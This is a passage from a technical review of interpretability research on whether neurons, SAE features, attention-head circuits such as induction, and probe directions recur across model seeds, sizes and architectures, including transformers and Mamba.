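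The match is also partial, because high-low frequency detectors compare two frequencies, whereas the mouse neurons also require a specific pattern in one part of the field. The tests of whether the neurons prefer boundaries between fine and coarse regions were run on the convolutional network, which might have introduced preferences that the neurons lack.

The result is still some evidence, because nobody used the mouse recordings to describe the detectors in InceptionV1, which makes the evidence new in Worrall's sense, and *Zoom In* had singled out this feature six years earlier. But without a threshold for what counts as a match, we can't estimate how likely a resemblance this loose was to arise by chance. The result falls well short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind. A researcher could get closer to that standard by setting a measure and a threshold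 before anyone repeats the experiment in monkeys.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Individual neurons match much less often in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in seed. They chose these because they should agree more than models that differ in size or architecture. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated each neuron in the first with every neuron in the other four.

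With that much text, chance correlations are tiny. But a neuron might match a random mixture of another model's neurons just as well as it matches any single one, and then there would be nothing special about individual neurons. The researchers therefore also multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix and searched the resulting mixtures for a match. A neuron's excess correlation is

ϱ = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

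Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if ϱ was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled place to put the threshold. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Universality might decline with model size, but three models are too few to tell.

The four comparisons gave similar results. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the average difference was about 0.1. This consistency is useful for prediction because a neuron with a close counterpart in one seed will usually have one in another.

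Universal neurons are mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect if they respond to something specific. The activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests and sorted the neurons into families.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they mostly occur |
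|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one particular word or piece of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Respond to the token's place in the text, whatever the token is | First three layers |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before, for instance if it contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Prediction | Raise the scores of a set of tokens, such as years | Second half |
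| Suppression | Lower the scores of a set of tokens | Last few layers |

The unigram family includes neurons that each respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Another family responds to topics and contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada, and is harder to test automatically.

The last two rows of the table describe a pattern across layers that doesn't depend on matching individual neurons. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and then suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. This appeared in all five seeds and was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

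Gurnee and colleagues also found a less obvious kind of neuron. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model has very large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It makes the residual stream larger, so the normalisation step before the output scales everything down, including the part that determines the scores. Raising the neuron's activation made the model's probabilities more even but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They found an even clearer case in GPT-2 small. Few people would have expected such "entropy neurons" from the architecture alone, so predicting one in a new seed would be a riskier test than predicting a neuron for the letter "b".

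### When universal neurons form, and what removing them does

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. It used 5 million tokens and compared the models in pairs, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training steps | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
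| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share of universal neurons, a much larger effect than 200,000 more training steps have. The first checkpoint was a quarter of the way through training, so the study shows that most universal neurons form before then, but not when. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest between about layers 2 and 5.

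Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons made very little difference. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. A comparison between equal numbers of neurons with weights of similar size would be more convincing, especially since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights.

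### Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model

Neurons are parts of the network itself, so a neuron with no counterpart in another seed reflects a difference between the two networks. SAE features also depend on how the SAE was trained, including its own random seed. If SAEs trained on two models yield different features, the models may differ, or the SAEs may have divided up similar activations differently. Researchers can measure the second effect by keeping the model fixed and retraining only the SAE with a different seed.

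In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They then paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is far above what chance would give for unrelated directions.

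Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the shared portion was 30%. The shared portion was smaller for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once, and it grew with longer training.

Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description was a good predictor of when it would be active. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

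Paulo and Belrose also warn that features can match across SAEs because the SAEs started from the same weights. Another team had used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match. The same problem may have affected McCann's decoder comparison.

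The largest study of this kind is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again changing only the SAE's starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average feature had a match in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the criterion was looser, the dictionary was half the size, and the model and type of layer were different.

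About half the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth were unstable and reappeared in 5% or fewer. These shares depended heavily on the type of SAE, even at similar levels of sparsity.

| How the SAE limits active features | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total feature strength | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
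| Only the 64 strongest features stay active (TopK) | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK, trained at several limits at once | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

Every row uses the same model and layer, so the number of unstable features must depend on something besides GPT-2. Too little training does not fully explain it either, because the unstable share for TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

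Unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable features, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

But the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same subspace, so they are not just noise. The researchers took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and found that these captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The individual features can still differ because many sets of directions can describe the same subspace. For example, if a model represents a property as a point in a plane, many sets of directions describe that plane equally well, and the seed may determine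 which set the SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, but the researchers say it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

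### Features in different models

To match SAE features across models, researchers can run the same text through both models and compare when the features are active. They cannot rely on cosines between decoder directions, because a rotation between the models would make those cosines meaningless.

Some evidence suggests that learned features agree across models. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between SAE features in different language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding features across architectures. But McCann's SAEs on different seeds of Pythia-70M agreed only moderately, even after rotation.

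These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline from SAEs retrained on the same model. Suppose that SAEs trained on models from two seeds share 60% of their features, while two SAEs trained on the same model share 75% by the same criterion. The difference between the models then accounts for only about 15 of the 40 percentage points that aren't shared.

Another option is to train one dictionary on both models at once, often called a crosscoder. It reads the activations of model A and model B on the same token, computes a single list of feature strengths z, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Training minimises

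‖h_A − D_A(z)‖² + ‖h_B − D_B(z)‖² + a penalty on active features

A feature counts as shared if its decoder vectors for both models are large, and as specific to model A if its vector for model B is close to zero. The researcher no longer has to match two dictionaries afterwards, and a rotation between the models causes no difficulty because each model has its own decoder.

The drawback of a joint dictionary is that its training objective favours shared features. If model A detects fur and model B detects dogs' bodies, the two will often be active together, and using one feature for both reduces the penalty. The dictionary's features may also vary with its training seed, so researchers should retrain it with different seeds to see which shared features recur. It needs activations from both models, so it provides no evidence about a model that nobody has inspected. Researchers can use it to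 test a prediction if they first state which features of A should have counterparts in B.

### What to predict in a new seed

SAE features that are active more often tend to be more stable across training seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequently active features recurred in all their SAEs, although a fair number of unshared features were also quite active. Universal neurons, however, are active less often than others in the same layer, probably because many ordinary neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. If so, the features most likely to recur would be specific but still common enough in the training data for every network to learn them.

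Closeness to the input or output is a less reliable predictor of agreement across seeds. It works fairly well for neurons. The first layer of AlexNet converged most, and GPT-2's universal neurons include many that detect single tokens near the input or adjust token scores near the output. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed less in the earliest layers and the last layer than in the middle, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally became more stable with depth.

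The content of a feature may be a better guide to its stability than either. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, and phrases for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. This is close to a prediction about individual features, though it concerns new SAEs on one model rather than new models.

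A researcher could reasonably predict that another seed of GPT-2 medium will have neurons for most of those 18 letters, a shift from prediction to suppression neurons near the end of the network, and at least one entropy neuron. Predicting a counterpart for a random neuron would fail about 99 times in 100, and it would also be a mistake to predict one for an SAE feature that responds to a rare word fragment.

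When an SAE feature fails to appear in the new seed, how often it reappears in SAEs retrained on the old model helps show whether the SAE or the model is responsible. Suppose it reappears in 95% of them. If the two models were alike, an SAE trained on the new one would miss the feature only about 5% of the time, so a miss is good evidence that the models differ. If the feature reappears in only 5% of the retrained SAEs, a miss would be likely even if the models were identical. For features between these extremes, training more SAEs on the new model helps. If the models were alike, a feature with a 75% chance of reappearing would be absent from all of three new SAEs only 1.6% of the time.

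An unstable feature is therefore a reason to doubt the SAE's choice of direction, but it gives little evidence about whether the model represents something there. A better prediction is that the new seed will contain the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this only for SAEs on a single model, but Li and colleagues' results on vision networks suggest that it could also hold between models.

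## Attention heads and circuits across seeds, sizes and architectures

A claim about a circuit can fail in a new model in more ways than a claim about a feature, because it covers how several parts of the network work together as well as what each part responds to. The best-studied circuit in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that copies repeated text.

### The induction circuit on nine tokens

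Take a short sequence of letters, each paired with the digit after it:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The next token should be 3, because 3 followed C the first time. The two heads that complete "Nathan" in GPT-2 would predict the 3 in the same way. The previous-token head records C at the position of the 3. The induction head then computes a query from the final C and a key from every position. The key at the 3 contains the record of C, so it matches the query best, and the induction head copies the 3.

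The share of attention that goes to position j is

exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where q is the query, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. If the 3 scores five points higher than each of the other eight positions, it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 8), or 95% of the attention. Without the record, the query could match only the tokens themselves. It would find the earlier C, and copying from there would predict another C.

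Training favours this circuit because most documents repeat names and phrases, and copying lowers the loss on the repeats. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. If the second half of an unusual surname has a probability of 0.001 without copying and 0.5 with it, copying cuts the loss on that token from 6.9 to 0.7. A model that can learn something like this circuit will therefore probably do so.

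For the same reason, finding that a new model copies repeated text is almost no evidence for this particular mechanism. Predictions about the record are more informative, such as which position holds it, which component put it there, and whether erasing it stops the copying.

### Across sizes and over training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described induction heads as a universal attention pattern, found in transformers ranging from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They extended the claim from the pattern to the circuit by analysing the weights that determine what the heads match and copy. The heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models became much better at in-context learning over the same period.

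Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and some have since disputed how much induction heads contribute to that. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples illustrate. Removing the function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads during training, which may be one reason induction heads had seemed so important.

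The dispute does not affect the evidence that the circuit exists. It is safe to predict that a new transformer language model will have induction heads, but much less safe to predict that removing them will stop it from learning from examples.

In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their tasks included the name task with John and Mary. The algorithm stayed the same over training and across sizes, but the heads carrying it out changed. A prediction that some head would do each job would have held up, but naming the head could have made it fail at a later checkpoint of the same model.

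### Steady timing, shifting layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for this kind of stability across seeds in heads that help a model tell a word's meanings apart. For example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb", and "friendly" shows that it means an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott measured how strongly each head attended from the noun to the word that shows its meaning. They also measured how well each model separated the meanings, by testing whether distances between its representations of "lamb" in different sentences tracked human ratings of how related the meanings were.

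Both measures changed sharply at similar times in all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. However, the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

This may repeat an earlier finding about previous-token heads rather than show something new about disambiguation. In the test sentences, the informative word came directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would also score highly. Trott had found the same split between layers 3 and 4, at a similar time, for previous-token heads in these models, and many of the heads are probably the same. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main version of Pythia-14M by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head then attended mainly to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".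 Rivière and Trott did not repeat the check on the nine seeds.

They also disabled heads in the main version by setting the heads' query and key weights to zero. Disabling the two candidate heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original disambiguation score than disabling other heads in that layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, the effect was about 30 times smaller and disappeared by the final layer. If other heads can make up for a missing one, predictions about the effect of removing a single head will often fail in larger models, even if the head does the same job there.

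Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a way to compare seeds without matching their heads. They studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each token in its context, they estimated whether each of the 16 heads helped or hindered the model's prediction of that token. They then plotted the tokens, placing those with similar lists of 16 estimates close together. Reordering the heads does not change the distances between these lists, so researchers can compare the plots for different seeds directly.

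Word endings, numbers and repeated phrases each had their own region in the plot, and the repeated phrases separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The plot also showed a previously unnoticed group of spaces and line breaks, which Wang and colleagues called the "spacing fin". They report that the plots for all four seeds were very similar, with the same kinds of token in the same places, apart from some differences.

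They judged this similarity mostly by eye. At the end of training, a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in the lists. It roughly measured how much the heads as a whole helped or hindered each token, and much of the resemblance could come from it. The spacing fin is a better basis for a prediction. Wang and colleagues attribute the importance of spaces partly to their tokeniser, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens. If so, the fin should shrink or vanish in a model whose tokeniser attaches spaces to words.

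### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also look different because the method for finding them is unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this instability within single models, as others had done by retraining SAEs. Their task was a longer version of the copying example. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target.

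Earlier work had found that models copy rare tokens less accurately, even though the rule is the same for every token. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition, to see whether models use a separate circuit for rare words. An automated search removed any connection between components if it made little difference to the output. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

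| Model | Average overlap between two circuits for the same band | Share of full-circuit accuracy from connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 13.7% |

The last column exaggerates how much larger models' mechanisms differ from word to word. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands overlapped by 36.6%, almost as much as two circuits for the same band. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions also excludes connections that a search misses by chance. If each search has a 70% chance of keeping a given connection, it will appear in all five conditions only 17% of the time, but in at least three of them 84% of the time. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the connections found in at least three conditions, they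 recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

They also added the connections found in only one condition to the shared core. The accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition they came from, so these connections were not specialised for rare or common words. The tests could detect real specialisation, since they found differences in both structure and function in small transformers trained to use different components for two rules.

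These comparisons were within each model, but the core contained the same kinds of head at every size. Previous-token heads were over-represented in the core in all five models. Heads with the induction pattern were over-represented in every model above 70 million parameters, and in Pythia-1.4B all 25 of them were in the core. These results support predicting which roles heads will play in a sixth model, but not its exact connections, because two searches of Pythia-1.4B agree on fewer than half of the connections.

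A prediction about a circuit also has to specify the test. The core of Pythia-1.4B copied correctly only about 12% of the time with just the selected connections, but about 97% of the time with every outgoing connection of the same components. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Tigges and colleagues compared whole heads and did not test whether the changes they saw between circuits affected what the circuits did.

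### Copying without attention heads

State space models such as Mamba have no attention heads, so any circuit they share with transformers has to use different parts. A simplified form of Mamba's main step is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t

where x_t is the current input, h_t is a state of fixed size, and a_t and b_t control what the state keeps and what it adds. Mamba cannot look back at an earlier token, only at what the state still holds. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it.

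In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Mamba with 130 million parameters to Pythia-160M, which had the same tokeniser and training corpus. They trained SAEs on both and looked for the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature. The best correlation averaged 0.74 in Mamba, compared with 0.76 in another seed of Pythia and 0.81 in new SAEs on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. However, the closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a letter or a punctuation mark, which any model with that tokeniser would probably have.

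Wang and colleagues then replaced activations along individual paths to trace how Mamba copies repeated text. The information passed mainly through the state in layer 17 of 24. In the nine-token example, a transformer stores the record of C at the 3. Mamba's convolution instead merges the C and the 3 and writes them into the state one token later, at the F.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found the same shift in a 370-million-parameter Mamba, using a harder version of the name task with three names. The convolution in layer 39 of 48 moved each name one position forward, and neither team could explain why.

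In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on sequences like the nine-token example, but with 32 pairs. They corrupted the earlier C, which made the models answer wrongly, and then restored the original activations at one position just before the second layer. If restoring them at the 3 brings back the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the C there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring them at the final C works instead, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.

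| Design | Probability of the right answer | After corrupting the earlier C | After restoring at the 3 | After restoring at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

These figures are for the largest models. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, stored the record in the same place as the transformer did. The other two designs, H3 and BaseConv, mostly failed at the task.

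By this test, Mamba does not use induction. But Arora and colleagues examined its layers and found that the convolution had moved the C to the next letter, the F, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, because it first associates the two tokens and then retrieves the association. Mamba therefore has the circuit if the correspondence criterion requires only these two stages, but not if it requires the record to be at the 3.

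Mamba failed to learn this task when its convolution could not reach the previous token. Arora and colleagues also cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that a transformer with one attention layer can learn induction if a convolution over two tokens supplies the previous one. Induction seems to need a component that records the previous token, but that component need not be an attention head.

Arora and colleagues then used a second task, in which the distance between the two associated tokens varies. Mamba could learn this task without the convolution, and it stored the record at the second token, as a transformer does. The same architecture can therefore produce either form of the circuit, depending on the task and the parts available, as one would expect under weak universality.

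The shift by one token has appeared in Mamba models of different sizes, on different tasks and in separate studies. It is therefore a good prediction for other Mamba models with a convolution. It is also a fairly risky one, because nothing in the transformer circuit suggests it. But without an explanation for the shift, there is little reason to expect it in other state space models.

Other evidence suggests that transformers and state-space models share algorithms but carry them out differently. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a retrieval mechanism in which one head condenses a stretch of text, such as an answer option, into a single token and a later head selects the relevant token. They found it in both kinds of model, but the patterns were smoother and less clear-cut in state-space models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space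 Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction appears, although this finding is based on the similarity between states rather than on an intervention.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

A structure that recurs across models may also help researchers predict how a new model will behave. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers and differed in seed, number of heads and weight decay.

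The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. The string (()) is valid under both rules, and ((( is valid under neither. Li and colleagues trained the models only on strings that were valid under both rules or neither, and every model classified them with at least 99% accuracy. They then tested the models on strings such as )( that are valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some models classified all of these as valid, others classified most of them as invalid, and many were in between.

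Li and colleagues used attention on the familiar kinds of string to predict how each model would treat the new strings. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and a string breaks the nesting rule if its depth is ever negative. The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated positions with negative depth from the rest. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule. The heads helped predict whether a model would apply the rule even among models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay.

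Li and colleagues found this correlation across models they had already trained and tested. Researchers could easily turn it into a prediction by training new seeds, inspecting their heads only on familiar strings, and recording which models are expected to reject `)(` before testing them.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal attention to every earlier token, models with heads that attended to negative depths got worse at applying the nesting rule. But models with another common type of head, which attends to positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, got better at it. The new strings all end at depth zero, so these heads attend to the positions that do not break the rule, which may be why they interfered with applying it.

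That result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their attention on the new strings. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads on familiar strings became detectors of negative depth on new ones. Anyone making a prediction would have to classify heads by familiar strings, and when Li and colleagues did so, removing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it is therefore weaker for heads that a researcher could identify in advance.

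A pattern can predict behaviour without causing it if both have the same cause. Suppose 30% of models learn to compute depth, and 90% of these apply the nesting rule, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose also that a depth-tracking head forms in 80% of the models that compute depth and 10% of those that do not, but that removing it has no effect on the output. A model with the head then has a 71% chance of applying the nesting rule, compared with 12% for a model without it, so finding the head would be very useful for prediction.

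Such a prediction holds only while the shared cause produces both the pattern and the behaviour, and a new architecture can break that link. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and, in its basic form, has no attention heads. Every LSTM that learned the familiar strings rejected more than 60% of the new ones, so all were closer to the nesting rule than to the counting rule. Predicting the counting rule from the absence of depth-tracking heads would have been wrong for all of them.

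## Probes and directions carried between model families

Before researchers can reuse a probe or steering vector in a second model, they have to fit a map from one activation space to the other. How well this should work depends on how similar different models' representations are. The best-known claim about that similarity is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

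*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever data and objectives they are trained with. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world. The paper gave three reasons to expect more convergence in larger models. A model that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

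Huh and colleagues tested for convergence between vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, where chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also expected less convergence where one kind of data carries information that another lacks, and in models built for a narrow task.

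Based on the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues expected the next generation of bigger and better models to be even more aligned. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with newer language models and found that the rise in alignment had levelled off. They also enlarged the collection of items searched for nearest neighbours. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs trained on the same kind of data stayed about as similar. With few items to choose from, both models may pick any car as the nearest neighbour of a car, but with millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption that names the same make.

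A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the two models do share something. Koepke and colleagues think they share coarse categories. Gröger and colleagues, who found little convergence except in shared neighbours after correcting for chance, instead proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is not a very local measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original hypothesis is about one of the strongest forms of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest.

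High similarity need not come from learning, either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, as measured by average CKA (0.864 versus 0.612).

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation for the similarity that does exist. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, which suits them for finding flowers. Bosch and colleagues argue that networks also have an Umwelt, set by their architecture, data and objective, and that two networks align to the extent that these overlap. Most of the vision models in such studies learned from photographs people took of human surroundings, often with human-named categories.

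Both hypotheses predict that two chatbots trained on similar web text will be alike, so finding this doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ for networks with very different data, designs or goals, which researchers have rarely compared. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that two models can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another, and argues that claims of convergence should therefore specify the inputs. The choice of inputs also matters a great deal when carrying a probe from one model to another.

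### A test on 110 pairs of models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The test used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, giving 110 ordered pairs.

For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and recorded the activations at the last token, scaled to length 1. They then used ridge regression, which fits a linear map but penalises large entries. If the rows of X and Y hold the source's and target's activations, with their averages subtracted, the map is

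W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A direction δ in the source becomes δW in the target. The "general" version of the map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including mathematics, law and programming.

Two of the tools the researchers carried between models were probes. To build the correctness direction, they took 50 questions with known answers, subtracted the average activation for each question's wrong answers from the activation for its right one, and averaged these differences. To answer a new question, they picked the candidate whose activation lay furthest along this direction. The sentiment probe is the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. For both probes, the researchers used the labels only in the source model.

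Armstrong and colleagues measured success on the questions by recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

Here E_native is the accuracy of the target's own correctness direction, E_carried is the accuracy of the carried direction, and E_0 is the accuracy without either, when the target picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scores 53% without a direction and 69% with its own. If a carried direction scored 65%, recovery would be (65 − 53)/(69 − 53), or 75%. A direction that picked answers at random would score about 25%, a recovery of −175%.

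Recovery can therefore be far below zero, as it was for the controls. One control was a random direction in the target model, and another was a random direction in the source model carried through the same general map.

| What the map was fitted on | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy of the sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
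| General questions and similar prompts from other data sets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5%, so the carried probe was as good once the map's training data included some reviews. The 16% result on ARC is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of models, runs from −23% to 46%, so the general map may have carried nothing useful on ARC.

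The source model's labels clearly helped. The best direction that Armstrong and colleagues could build without labels, using the target's own activations on the same 200 ARC questions, recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. With ten reviews, a carried sentiment probe was about nine points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews in the target. A direction that controls refusal also transferred well when the map's training data included suitable prompts.

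Two models can show high recovery without being very similar. Suppose we replace the source model with a list that marks each candidate answer as right or wrong. Regressing the target's activations on these marks gives the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers, which is almost exactly its own correctness direction. The list would therefore recover nearly 100%. So when the map is fitted on data that includes the task prompts, high recovery shows that both models represent which answers are right, but not that they compute this in the same way.

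The controls also vary only the direction, and none uses an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues found that a sentiment probe works better than chance on a BERT with random weights, so part of the sentiment result might appear even without training. Carrying the probe between two untrained models would show how much.

### Why a map fails where it has no data

The general map did badly on ARC even though the general questions used to fit it included 600 from ARC. This happened because the map was fitted on activations from questions alone, while the correctness direction is applied to activations from a question followed by a candidate answer.

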